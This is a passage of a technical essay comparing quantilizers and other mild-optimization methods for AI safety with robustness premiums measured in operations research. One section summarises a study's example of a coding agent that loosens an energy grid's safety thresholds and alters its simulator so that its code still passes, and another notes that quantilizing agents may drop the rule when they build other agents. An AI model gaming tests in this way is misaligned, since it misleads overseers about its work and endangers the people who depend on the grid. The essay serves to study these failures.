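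Over time, a quantilizer mainly accumulates departure from its base distribution. If it quantilizes each of T steps separately, each step can make an action up to 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, so a complete sequence can become up to q^(−T) times as likely. With q = 0.1 and ten steps, this factor is ten billion.

The alternative is to treat a whole plan as one action and quantilize once. For example, if a plan has 100 steps whose scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 under the base distribution, the best possible total is 100.

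| Method | Average total | Largest rise in a plan's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 50.0 | none |
| Whole plan, q = 0.1 | 55.1 | 10 times |
| Each step, q = 0.977 | 51.1 | 10 times |
| Each step, q = 0.1 | 95.0 | 10^100 times |

Quantilizing each step at 10% loses only 5 points but makes the cap on whole plans meaningless. Quantilizing the whole plan keeps the cap at 10 but loses 45 points. Intermediate values of q give results between these two, but no setting in this example gives both a tight cap on whole plans and a small loss.

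The cap on plans matters if steps that are harmless individually can cause harm in combination. If each step's harm is separate, the looser arrangement may be good enough. MIRI acknowledged the difficulty when it announced the quantilizer proposal, reporting that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

### Kinds of satisficing

A satisficer with threshold t loses between zero and s_max − t, depending on which acceptable action it takes. If it draws from the base distribution until an action passes, it is in effect a quantilizer whose q is the share of actions above the threshold. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a threshold of 0.9, it loses 0.05 on average. If it instead considers the most ambitious plans first, it may lose nothing, but only by choosing a highest-scoring action, as a maximizer would.

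Even the random version behaves differently from a quantilizer when a task becomes harder. Suppose the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution, so that 1% of actions pass. If every score then falls by one standard deviation, only about 0.04% pass. The satisficer still reaches its threshold, but it now makes some actions more than 2,000 times as likely as the base distribution does, up from 100 times. A 0.01-quantilizer would still make no action more than 100 times as likely, and its score would fall instead.

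A satisficer can also reach its threshold by building a maximizer, but MIRI notes that this is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize, because such a step may be highly unusual under a base distribution of human actions. This protection depends entirely on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep the quantilizing rule when it improves itself or builds other agents.

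Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s, described decision makers who stop at the first good-enough option because searching and calculating take effort, even if they know exactly what they want. Stopping early can leave them better off overall when further search would take more effort than the improvement is worth. A quantilizer doesn't save effort in this way. It has to score enough actions to know which ones belong in its top fraction, and then, by design, it passes up the best of them.

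Operations researchers use the word in yet another sense. In the "robust satisficing" of Long, Sim and Zhou, a planner first fixes a target τ, such as 95% of the nominal optimum. The planner then looks for the decision x with the smallest k for which

$$E_P[f(x)] \ge \tau - k\,d(P,\hat{P}) \quad \text{for every distribution } P$$

Here P̂ is the nominal distribution and d is a distance between distributions, so k measures how quickly the result can fall below the target as the model gets worse. If the nominal model is right, the distance is zero and the expected result is at least τ. A target of 95% therefore limits the robustness premium to 5%.

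The planner accepts a modest target but searches as hard as possible for the smallest k, and it assumes f is the correct objective. If f leaves out some harm, nothing in the procedure makes the chosen plan less likely to cause that harm. So despite the word "satisficing", a small loss from robust satisficing is a robustness premium, and it is little evidence of how much performance an AI satisficer would lose.

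### Whether quantilizing gains enough

All these costs assume that the system can find the top fraction of its base distribution. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) argues that this takes too much computing for the capability it adds. In Jermyn's view, the natural way to build a quantilizer is to train a generative model on human behaviour, ask it to act as a good person attempting the task, draw about 1/q answers and return the best, though strictly this is best-of-N. A single draw should be about as safe and as capable as a random good person, so it is very unlikely either to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry.

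More draws improve the result slowly, because halving q adds one bit of selection but doubles the number of draws. A thousand draws provide about ten bits and a million about twenty. If scores are normally distributed, going from a thousand draws to a million raises the best score from 3.2 to 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. Jermyn thinks developers would probably do better to spend the computing on larger models and longer training. More selection also weakens the safety guarantee, as does a prompt that asks for an unusually capable person.

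One commenter on the post replied that Jermyn had made the wrong comparison, because quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that do not imitate anyone and need not be safer than the generative model they draw from. The commenter limited this defence to cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. In those cases, good actions are also common under the base distribution, and a quantilizer with the right objective loses little performance.

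The same commenter suggested reducing the computation by training a second model on the filtered answers, so that the developer has to filter only once. Carey had already built quantilizers for simple games and control tasks in a similar way, by training them to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. But filtering discards data. Of Carey's 3,835 demonstrations for one task, only about 38 remain at q = 0.01.

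Another commenter proposed letting the base distribution drift by feeding the model's own outputs back into its training. A request for fairly good biology research would then yield better work over time, and the developer would never ask for anything exceptional by the current standard. Jermyn granted that this seemed better than asking directly for a superhuman model, but worried that a continuous path might still lead from an average human to a dangerous model. The arithmetic supports that worry. If each round keeps the top tenth of the previous round's outputs, six rounds can make an output a million times as likely as it was under the original human distribution, even though no single round exceeds a factor of ten.

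The drift proposal and the filtered training set both make a low q easier to reach, which removes one practical reason for keeping it high. *Embedded Agency* warns that raising the permitted risk will seem to improve performance until a failure that may be sudden. A developer who measures only the proxy score would see the performance lost under a correct objective shrink with every cut in q, and could not tell from that score when to stop.

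## Theory: quantilizing as insurance against an unknown harm

Jessica Taylor's analysis of quantilizers gives a rule for how far to lower q if a developer can bound the base distribution's average hidden loss. With such a bound, quantilizing is a form of robust optimization, and its correct-objective cost is a robustness premium in the strict sense. This is the strongest argument for carrying measured premiums over to mild optimization.

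### Taylor's guarantee

Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, U(a) its proxy score and L(a) its hidden loss, which is never negative. Suppose the hidden loss averages at most k under the base distribution. Because of the cap described earlier, a q-quantilizer's distribution Q never exceeds D/q for any action, so

$$E_Q[L] = \sum_a Q(a)\,L(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,L(a) \;\le\; \frac{k}{q}$$

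Quantilizing limits the average harm even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or why. MIRI gives the example of a system that must make money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash. If human trades cause an average of $10 of damage each, including the tiny chance of a crash, a 0.01-quantilizer's trades cause an average of at most $1,000 each. In the earlier example with ten actions, a harm of 300 on one action in ten gives an average harm, k, of 30. The 0.3-quantilizer's average loss was 100, which is exactly the limit of 30/0.3.

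Taylor also proved that no strategy with an equally good worst case has a higher proxy score. Suppose a strategy S takes some action a more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution D does. If a causes a hidden loss of k/D(a) and every other action causes none, the average loss is k under D but k × S(a)/D(a) under S, which is more than k/q. A strategy that matches the quantilizer's guarantee must therefore keep every action within the 1/q cap. Among strategies that do, the quantilizer scores highest, for the reason given earlier.

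A strategy that takes an action outside the base distribution has no guarantee, since the harm from that action could be any size without changing k. Carey applies this to systems that add the proxy score to a measure of how closely an action resembles human behaviour, then take the action with the highest total. If actions form a continuum, the base distribution gives each one a probability of zero, so the loss has no limit.

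### Choosing q

Subtracting the largest possible hidden loss from the average proxy score gives the value a quantilizer guarantees, E_Q[U] − k/q. The best q is easy to find. Start with the top action and keep adding the next one for as long as its proxy score is higher than the current guarantee. For the ten actions, this gives:

| Average hidden loss k | Best q | Guaranteed value | Cost if the objective was right |
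|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 88.5 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 43.0 | 19.5 |

The last column fits the definition of a robustness premium. The quantilizer has the best worst case over the set of all objectives whose hidden loss averages at most k, and the column shows how much it gives up when the nominal objective is right.

But the planner who foresaw one particular stress gave up 2 points on these same ten actions, while the quantilizer gives up anywhere from 0 to 19.5 points. A premium depends on the uncertainty set as well as on the problem. A small premium for guarding against errors in a demand forecast does not establish how much a planner would give up, on the same grid, to guard against a set of objectives.

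### When the proxy may also underrate actions

Taylor's guarantee assumes that the proxy never underrates an action. Carey relaxes this in what he calls a robust reward problem. The agent knows the proxy U and a distribution D of human demonstrations. It does not know the implicit reward I, which may be positive or negative. The demonstrations limit I, because a teacher may leave something out of the instructions but then has to show it by example. Carey takes this to mean that I averages at least −k over the demonstrations. The agent then looks for the strategy S that solves

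$$\max_S \;\min_{I\in\mathcal{I}:\;E_D[I]\ge -k}\; E_S[U+I]$$

where 𝓘 is the set of implicit rewards that the designers consider possible. The form is the robust planner's, with an unknown objective in place of unknown data.

If losses can be of any size but no action is better than its score by more than c, a quantilizer still has the best guarantee, though a weaker one. It is now

$$E_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

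The last term appears because unseen gains on the actions the quantilizer skips can offset larger harms on the ones it takes. With the ten actions, k = 30 and c = 10, the 0.3-quantilizer's largest average loss rises from 100 to about 123.

The result changes when losses are bounded and gains are not. Medical research might be like this, if failed treatments never leave the laboratory. If no action can lose more than c, a maximizer loses at most c, and an agent that imitates the demonstrations loses at most k on average. A quantilizer with q below 1 may lose the full c, because large gains on the actions it skips can keep the overall average loss at k while every action it takes is as bad as possible. With a k of 30 and a c of 50, the maximizer guarantees 50 points on the ten actions, the 0.3-quantilizer 48 and the imitator 41.4. If c is 100, the figures are 0, −2 and 41.4. Carey proves that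 no strategy can guarantee more than the better of maximizing and imitating.

If neither gains nor losses have a limit, only imitating the demonstrators has a guarantee. Any other strategy takes some actions more often than they do and others less often. For the 0.3-quantilizer, the top three actions might each carry a loss of 700 and the other seven a gain of 300. The average over the demonstrations is then zero, but the quantilizer loses 700. Doubling all the amounts doubles the quantilizer's loss and leaves the average at zero.

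The case for quantilizing requires that unforeseen harms may be large but that the ordinary actions the quantilizer gives up do not have large unforeseen benefits. This asymmetry held in only one of the three simulated tasks on which Carey tested quantilizers.

### The same formulas with the roles reversed

Quantilizers share some formulas with robust optimization, which can make the two methods look more alike than they are. Suppose the ten values from the example are one plan's results under ten equally likely demand scenarios. An adversary may multiply the probability of any scenario by up to 1/0.3. To do the most damage, the adversary puts all probability on the worst three scenarios, which average 40. The 0.3-quantilizer has the same cap but puts all its probability on the best three actions, which average 98.

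If no outcome's probability can exceed 1/q times its baseline, an agent choosing the distribution can raise the expected value to the mean of the best fraction q of outcomes, and an adversary can lower it to the mean of the worst fraction q. Planners call the mean of the worst fraction the conditional value at risk, and Affognon and colleagues use it to judge their reservoir policies.

The relative-entropy identity has the same two uses. For any quantity X with distribution P,

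$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\log E_P\!\left[e^{\gamma X}\right] = \max_Q\left\{E_Q[X] - \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\right\}$$

and the Q that attains the maximum follows the exponential rule described earlier, with a temperature of 1/γ. In the reservoir model of Affognon and colleagues, the identity gives a softened choice of water releases when X is the negative of cost, and a pessimistic inflow forecast when X is the cost.

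The arithmetic is the same in both uses. Suppose a drought costs 100 and has a 10% probability, other conditions cost nothing, and γ is 0.02. The pessimistic forecast raises the probability of drought to 45%. Now suppose that one base action in ten scores 100 and the rest score 0. An agent with the same γ takes the good action 45% of the time.

However, the parameters affect caution in opposite ways in quantilizers and robust planners. Lowering q makes a quantilizer more like a maximizer, but it makes a robust planner more careful by giving its adversary more freedom. Raising γ has the same effects. A curve of premiums across robustness settings therefore cannot be reused for mild optimization by matching parameter values.

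### Penalties as protection against a changed reward

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns its policy by trial and error, offers a closer connection. Developers often add a bonus for acting randomly (maximum-entropy learning) or a penalty for departing from a base policy. Several groups have proved that these terms protect a policy against changes in its reward.

Randomness can help when the agent does not know its goal. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, imagine a cookie in one of two jars. An agent that always looks in the same jar may never find it. They measure a policy by the expected number of attempts until it succeeds, and prove that the best policy tries each option with a probability proportional to the square root of the chance that it is right. If the chances are 80% and 20%, the agent should look in the first jar two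 times out of three, and it needs 1.8 attempts on average. Randomness helps partly because the agent has no memory. An agent that remembered its first attempt would look in the likelier jar and then in the other, and would need only 1.2 attempts on average.

Eysenbach and Levine's second argument, which does not involve repeated attempts, is that an opponent can exploit a player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors, but not one who chooses at random. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, calculated exactly how much a policy can lose in the worst case. Suppose the rewards of the actions may be wrong, and the square root of the summed squared errors is at most α. The policy then loses at most α times the square root of the sum of its squared action probabilities. An agent that always takes one action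 can lose α, while one that chooses evenly among ten actions can lose only about 0.32α, because the errors would have to lower all ten rewards at once. Subtracting this penalty from the reward gives the same answer as searching for the worst case. On a small grid problem, it allowed Derman and colleagues to compute a robust plan in 0.03 seconds instead of two minutes.

For the KL penalty, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which changes in reward the policy withstands. Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the reward of action a falls, π₀ the base policy and λ the temperature. The protected set contains every change for which

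$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\lambda} \le 1$$

For any change in this set, the policy's true average reward is at least its penalized score under the original reward. The worst change lowers the reward of each action a by λ log(π(a)/π₀(a)). This reduces the reward of actions that the policy π takes more often than the base policy π₀ does, and in return it has to raise the reward of actions that π takes less often.

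Like Carey's problem, this one assumes a safe base policy, since by Jensen's inequality no change in the protected set lowers the base policy's average reward. But the set allows much smaller harms than Taylor's set does. If an action has a base probability of p, its reward can fall by at most λ log(1/p), however much the other rewards rise. For a one-in-a-million action and a temperature λ of 0.05, the limit is 0.69. Taylor's set includes a harm of 1,000 on the same action even when k is only 0.001.

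The difference matters in the earlier example, where one base action in a million scored 1 and the rest scored 0. At a temperature of 0.05, the penalized agent took the good action 99.8% of the time. Its guarantee holds if the action's true reward is at least 0.31. If the action carried a hidden loss of 1,000, the agent would lose about 998 on average, while a 0.01-quantilizer would lose at most 0.1. A chi-squared penalty, which grows with the square of the probability ratio, falls between the two because the harm it can protect against grows with the square root of 1/p.

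Brekelmans and colleagues also correct an earlier result. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that the maximum-entropy objective equals a worst case over a set of rewards. Their set left out the original reward, and their analysis suggested that a larger bonus for randomness might reduce robustness. Brekelmans and colleagues trace both oddities to using entropy instead of divergence from a base policy. When the formula includes the base policy, the set contains the original reward, and a stronger penalty for diverging from that policy protects against more.

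*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves the most general theorem, which is that for a broad class of penalties, the best penalized policy is also optimal without the penalty for some worst-case reward. This property can be weaker than it sounds. Brekelmans and colleagues show that under a KL penalty, the worst-case change to the reward makes every action the policy uses equally good, so in a one-step problem any choice among those actions is optimal.

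Under these theorems, the cost of a penalty when the objective is correct is a robustness premium, as it is for a quantilizer under Taylor's theorem, but the premium need not be small. In the grid-world experiments of Brekelmans and colleagues, the policy with the heaviest penalty withstood the strongest adversary but had a lower penalized score, while the policy with the lightest penalty barely differed from a maximizer.

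### Where the likeness ends

The algebra is nearly the same whether the data or the objective is unknown, because the planner maximizes a worst case either way. But the size of the uncertainty set is harder to choose when the objective is unknown. A grid operator with ten years of demand records can check how far demand has strayed from forecasts and size the set to match. Designers have no comparable record for k, because their data omit the harm that k is supposed to measure.

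Watching the base distribution helps only a little. If 3,000 human actions pass without harm, the designers can be 95% confident that harm occurs less than about once in 1,000 actions. But k is the frequency of harm multiplied by its size. If the size is 1,000 points, k could be as high as 1, and if it is a million points, k could be as high as 1,000. The observations also can't limit the estimated frequency if the observers wouldn't recognize the harm.

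The guarantee also depends on the base distribution being what the designers think it is. Suppose an action does a million points of harm and humans take it once in a billion times, so it contributes 0.001 to k. If a model of human behaviour produces it once in ten thousand times, the contribution is 100. A robust planner's nominal model can be just as wrong, but its uncertainty set is meant to cover that error. A quantilizer has no equivalent, because all its protection is relative to the base distribution.

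The sets also differ in shape, which has the most direct effect on how much performance is lost. In a typical planning problem, an error affects similar plans in similar ways. High demand hurts every plan that keeps little capacity in reserve, so a planner can gain protection by adding a little reserve, and in a smooth problem a small change loses little performance. Taylor's set allows all the harm to fall on one action while similar actions are harmless, so a small change doesn't give reliable protection. The agent can only spread its choices over many actions, and how much it loses depends on how many good actions the base distribution contains.

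Designers could shrink the set by adding information. If they knew that harm comes through a few recognizable channels, or that similar plans are about equally harmful, a much smaller premium might give the same protection. That would be ordinary robust optimization against harms they could describe. Quantilizing is for the remaining harms, and its premium is high in some problems because it uses so little information about them.

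### When weaker optimization recovers true value

Guarantees describe the worst case, but the average value a mild optimizer recovers depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed, especially how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution is light-tailed if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly.

Suppose an action's proxy score is its true value plus an independent error, and true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table gives the average true value of actions with a given proxy score, for three kinds of error.

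| Distribution of the error | Proxy score 10 | Proxy score 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Power law, density falling as 1/x⁴ | about 0.4 | about 0.2 |

With normal errors, a score of 10 most likely comes from equal parts value and error, so a higher score always means a better action. With power-law errors, which are heavy-tailed, it most likely comes from an enormous error on an action of ordinary value. Exponential errors are the borderline case, in which extra optimization raises the score without changing the true value.

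When errors are normally distributed, more caution therefore does not increase the true value obtained, as with the equally noisy estimates discussed earlier. The average true value rises from 1.24 for a 0.1-quantilizer to 1.88 for a 0.01-quantilizer and 2.38 for a 0.001-quantilizer, which is the least cautious of the three.

With power-law errors, the average true value is zero for pure imitation and falls back towards zero as q becomes very small, so some q in between is best. Maximizing the proxy loses the value that moderate selection could have achieved, and so does using too small a q, because most actions in the top fraction are then there due to error. The cap on how often the quantilizer takes any one action does not prevent this.

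A KL penalty can fail even when it keeps the policy very close to the base policy. Suppose an action has an error of one million and a base probability of 10⁻¹⁸, which is about what the power law implies. A policy that takes this action once in 1,000 times, and otherwise follows the base policy, raises its average proxy score by 1,000 while diverging from the base policy by only about 0.03. Yet 99.9% of its actions are ordinary ones, and its true value has hardly changed. A 0.01-quantilizer could take the same action at most once in 10¹⁶ draws.

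In this model, even a maximizer of a heavy-tailed proxy does about as well on average as the base distribution, so its optimization is wasted but causes no particular harm. Mild optimization helps more if strongly optimizing a wrong objective leaves the world worse off than doing nothing would.

### A 2026 result on fixed objectives

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study that possibility in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their example, a coding agent maintains an energy grid's software. Its designers reward it for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Both scores improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An agent that made random changes would be unlikely to get any of them accepted.

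Marklund and colleagues compare two baselines in their model. The first is the value of the best policy that uses no information about the environment or the designers' wishes, which is close to leaving things as they are. The second is the value of competently maximizing an objective unrelated to those wishes. They assume the second is much lower, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

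Their first theorem sets a minimum for the information that a fixed objective must contain if a highly capable agent is to stay above the threshold. If v is the threshold, p the highest expected chance of achieving any particular outcome on purpose, and w slightly above the value of maximizing an unrelated objective, the objective must carry at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{w} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-w}\right]$$

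bits of information about what the designers want. The bracket is roughly the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because most outcomes turn out to be impossible, so the designers have to supply a long list of alternatives.

The size of this minimum depends on the inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, a w of 0.001 and a p of one in a million, it is about four million bits, or only half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive amounts by assuming that each outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the list needs millions or billions of outcomes. But the bracket measures the information needed to find some safe outcome, which may be far less than a full description of one. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes.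 Marklund and colleagues argue that this need not shorten the list much, since similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

Marklund and colleagues prove a theorem relevant to mild optimization, for an agent with a KL penalty for leaving the best uninformed policies. However little information an objective is allowed to carry, some objective within that limit does better than the uninformed baseline when pursued with some limited amount of optimization. The only condition is that some of the uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. A small first step away from the baseline changes the true value in proportion to the covariance between the proxy and the true value among those policies. If the covariance is positive, a small enough amount of optimization helps, even if a large amount would be catastrophic.

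This supports the idea that a weakened optimizer can recover a great deal when its objective is wrong. The theorem does not measure how much value weakening loses when the objective is right, because it compares the restrained agent with the uninformed baseline, not with an agent that maximizes the right objective. It also does not identify which objective or how much optimization works. The gain over the baseline could be tiny, and to find the best setting, designers would have to observe true value, which they built the proxy to avoid doing.

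## Benchmark calculations of the price of robustness

A robustness premium is much easier to measure than the true value that a weakened AI system recovers, because a planner can solve the same problem twice, once with the nominal data and once with protection, and compare the predicted results. Operations researchers have done this on standard test problems since about 2000, and the best-known premiums range from under 1% to about 7%.

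### Ninety test problems

In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) studied 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection that developers use to test optimization software. Most of them come from real applications. In a linear program, the objective and the constraints are weighted sums of the quantities to be chosen.

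NETLIB doesn't label its uncertain coefficients, so the researchers judged by appearance. A coefficient like 8.598819 probably describes some technical process that nobody has measured to seven digits, while a coefficient of 1 probably reflects the structure of the problem. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) gives the exact rule, which treated a coefficient as certain if it belonged to an equation or was a fraction with a denominator of at most 100, and as uncertain otherwise.

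They then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01% and checked whether the nominal optimum still satisfied its constraints. In 13 of the 90 problems, it violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of the required level. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, report that the violation exceeded 100% in six of these problems and reached 210,000% in PILOT4. Yet protecting against errors of 0.1%, ten times larger, worsened the objective by less than 1% in every problem.

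*Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* (Nemirovski, 2012) sets out in full a constraint from PILOT4 that helps explain how a small change to a plan can prevent such large violations. The constraint requires one quantity to exceed a weighted sum of others by at least 23.4. In the nominal optimum, the quantity is about 104,958 and the sum about 104,935, so the plan meets the requirement with no margin. If every uncertain weight is off by 0.1% in the worst direction, the sum rises by about 105, and the plan misses the requirement by 450% of 23.4. Raising the first quantity by 105, a change of only 0.1%, would repair the plan if the other constraints allow it.

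Treating equations as exact also helps keep these premiums low. A fixed plan usually can't satisfy an equation for every possible value of its coefficients. Nemirovski gives an example in which an uncertain inequality has a robust plan, but has none once the planner rewrites it as an equation by adding a variable for the unused amount. Treating the equations in NETLIB as uncertain could have left some problems with no robust plan.

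### Protecting against some errors at once

The simplest form of robust planning assumes that every uncertain coefficient takes its worst value at once. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a less demanding version. The planner chooses a number Γ for each constraint and protects it against any Γ of its coefficients taking their worst values at once.

Suppose a constraint requires the sum of a_j x_j to stay at or below b, and each of its n uncertain coefficients a_j may be off by up to d_j. The protected constraint is

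$$\sum_j a_j x_j + \max_{|S|\le \Gamma}\; \sum_{j\in S} d_j\,|x_j| \;\le\; b$$

where S is the group of coefficients whose errors would do the most damage. With Γ = 0 there is no protection, and with Γ = n the plan withstands every combination of errors. If Γ isn't a whole number, one further coefficient goes partly wrong.

A plan can survive more than Γ errors, because some of them will probably help. If the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, the chance of breaking the constraint is at most e^(−Γ²/2n). Bertsimas and Sim also derived a sharper bound, which is roughly

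$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma-1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table shows how large Γ must be for the sharper bound to fall to 1%.

| Uncertain coefficients | Γ needed | Share of coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 26 | 13 | 50% |
| 200 | 34 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 105 | 5% |

The required Γ grows only with the square root of n, so a constraint with many uncertain coefficients needs relatively little protection. *When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal* (2026) describes the resulting uncertainty set as one of the most popular in practice. According to *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026), researchers still largely don't know how to build such a set from data in a principled way.

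Bertsimas and Sim tested the method on three problems. In one, a knapsack problem, a planner chooses which of 200 items to pack under a weight limit. Each item may weigh up to 10% more or less than its stated weight. The best selection that ignores this uncertainty has a value of 5,592. Giving up 1.54% of that value reduces the chance of exceeding the limit to at most 0.57%. Full protection, which means planning as if every item were 10% heavier, lowers the value by 5.5%. It effectively reduces capacity by about 9%, but value falls by less because the planner drops the items worth least for their weight.

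The second problem is a portfolio of 150 stocks, whose expected return factors rise evenly from about 1.15 to 1.20 as their risk increases. An unprotected planner puts everything into the stock with the highest expected return and expects 1.200 per unit invested. With moderate protection, the planner spreads the money across stocks and expects 1.168. In simulations that assumed the ranges were correct, protection raised the lowest return factor from 0.911 to 1.125.

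The portfolio's premium is 2.7% of the final sum but 16% of the expected profit. It is also nearly two-thirds of the difference between the best stock and the worst, which is the most that choosing stocks well could add. This premium can be compared with the cost of mild optimization only if both use the same denominator.

For PILOT4, Bertsimas and Sim assumed errors of up to 2%, twenty times larger than those in the NETLIB study's protected plans, and protection worsened the objective value by about 7%. They explain that each constraint has few uncertain coefficients, so assuming that only some are wrong does little to reduce this loss. The constraint described above has 27 uncertain coefficients, but only seven of them multiply quantities above zero in the nominal optimum, and one of those seven terms makes up half the sum. Errors in the other terms are unlikely to cancel an error in that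 one.

### When the nominal optimum is out of reach

All these premiums are measured against the nominal optimum's predicted result, which may be unattainable. Ben-Tal and colleagues give the example of a company that makes a drug from either of two raw materials. The second is slightly cheaper per gram of active ingredient, but the amount of active ingredient it contains varies by 2%, compared with 0.5% for the first. The nominal optimum uses only the second material and has a predicted profit of $8,820. The robust plan uses only the first and guarantees $8,295, 6% less.

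If the second material falls 2% short, the company has to produce 2% less of the drug, and its profit drops to $6,929. Ben-Tal and colleagues assume that this happens half the time, so the nominal plan earns $7,843 on average. The robust plan earns $525 less than the nominal plan would without a shortfall, but $452 more than the nominal plan's average. It does better on average if the shortfall happens more than about 28% of the time.

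The gap can be far more misleading in engineering. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's survey describes an antenna built from 40 rings, whose designer wants to minimize the signal sent in unwanted directions. The nominal design has a stray signal of 0.018, while two robust designs have 0.065 and 0.110, so by this measure their premiums are very large. But these premiums compare the robust designs with an antenna that nobody can build, because the strength of each ring can't be set exactly. With random errors of up to 0.1%, the nominal design's stray signal ranged from 97 to 536 across a hundred simulated antennas, while that of the robust designs barely changed.

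The premium can be small even when the nominal design is fragile. In the same survey, a robust framework of bars bends 0.24% more under its main load than the nominal design. Under the worst of the small additional loads, the nominal design bends more than 3,000 times as much as the robust one.

Researchers can similarly overstate the cost of mild optimization if they measure it in proxy score when the proxy is wrong, because part of the maximizer's lead may then have no real value. The correct-objective cost can't be discounted in this way, because it is defined for the case where the proxy is right and the maximizer's score is real.

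### Why these premiums are small

The premium in the NETLIB study seems to have been low mainly because the errors were tiny. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski tried two forms of protection, one against the worst value of every coefficient at once and one that assumed random errors would partly cancel. Both gave similar results, so cancellation can't explain much of the low premium. PILOT4's premium of about 7% at an error of 2% also suggests that error size matters a great deal.

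Cancellation matters more in the knapsack problem, where it accounts for the difference between 5.5% and 1.54%. Suppose 100 items should weigh 25 each, but each is 2.5 too heavy or too light. At worst, the total is 250 too heavy, but if the errors are independent, its standard deviation is only 25. A reserve of 75 is therefore nearly always enough.

*Robust linear Optimization*, a section of a software manual by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, gives an investment example in which independence makes an even larger difference. An investor can choose among 300 assets, from bank savings that certainly return 1.04 to a risky asset that returns 2.00 on average but could return only 0.85. If all the assets could return their minimum at the same time, the robust choice is to keep everything in the bank. If their errors are independent, an equal split among the 300 returns 1.52 on average, and the chance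 of getting less than 1.29 is below one in ten million. But if the assumption is wrong and all the assets do return their minimum together, the equal split returns about 0.94, less than the bank's 1.04.

Robust planners also keep their premiums low by still optimizing as hard as they can. An invented version of the knapsack problem shows how much this helps. Suppose there are 200 items of equal weight, with values spread evenly from 20 to 60. The knapsack has room for 160 of them, and any item may turn out up to 10% heavier. The quantilizer in the last row draws from the best 1% of random selections of 160 items.

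| Method | Total value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal optimum | 7,040 | 0 |
| Robust plan, Γ = 37 | 6,926 | 1.6% |
| Robust plan, full protection | 6,598 | 6.3% |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 6,575 | 6.6% |

The robust planner with Γ = 37 searches the whole problem, so the four items it leaves out are the least valuable ones. The quantilizer fills the available room, but often with the wrong items. A random selection averages 6,400, so the quantilizer achieves only about a quarter of the possible improvement over that average. People would pack better than at random, so the quantilizer would lose less if it sampled from human choices instead.

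### The same conditions with a wrong objective

If every error had a small known limit, a wrong objective would be fairly harmless, as the 2ε bound in the first section implies, and designers would have little reason to weaken the optimizer. The NETLIB study based its limit on a judgement about how precisely people can measure technical quantities. Nothing comparable limits the size of a harm that nobody thought to include in the score.

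Engineers who worry about errors they can't list usually leave margins much larger than 0.1%. Ben-Tal and colleagues mention that railway bridge designers often make bars 30 to 50% thicker to allow for inaccurate models and rare conditions. Steel is only part of what a bridge costs, so the extra thickness can't be read directly as a premium, but it suggests that the NETLIB figures are a poor guide to the premium for guarding against vaguely understood errors.

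Independent errors can also stop cancelling when an optimizer chooses options by their scores. Suppose a system makes 200 decisions, each between two options of equal true value, and each option's score is independently too high or too low by 1 with equal probability. If the system ignores the scores, the errors mostly cancel, and Bertsimas and Sim's bound gives at most a 0.57% chance that they total more than 36.8. If it always picks the higher score, that score is too high in three decisions out of four on average. The total error then averages 100 and almost always exceeds 36.8, even though the errors in the options' scores are still as small and independent as before.

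A 0.01-quantilizer that draws from the highest-scoring 1% of random complete plans has an average total error of about 27. It still favours overrated options, but much less than the maximizer does. In this example the options are equally good, so the maximizer's plan is worth less than its score but no less than any other plan. The maximizer would lose true value if the overrated options got their high scores by causing harm that the score left out.

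Data errors can also line up in this way, through the optimizer's curse. The bound assumes that, given the nominal data, the true values are as likely to be higher as lower. Ben-Tal and colleagues caution that planners may know how measurements scatter around the truth without knowing how the truth scatters around a particular measurement. Full protection avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on errors cancelling out. For errors that an optimizer seeks out, the 5.5% knapsack premium is therefore a better comparison than the 1.54% premium, but even that comparison requires a list of the possible errors and a limit on each.

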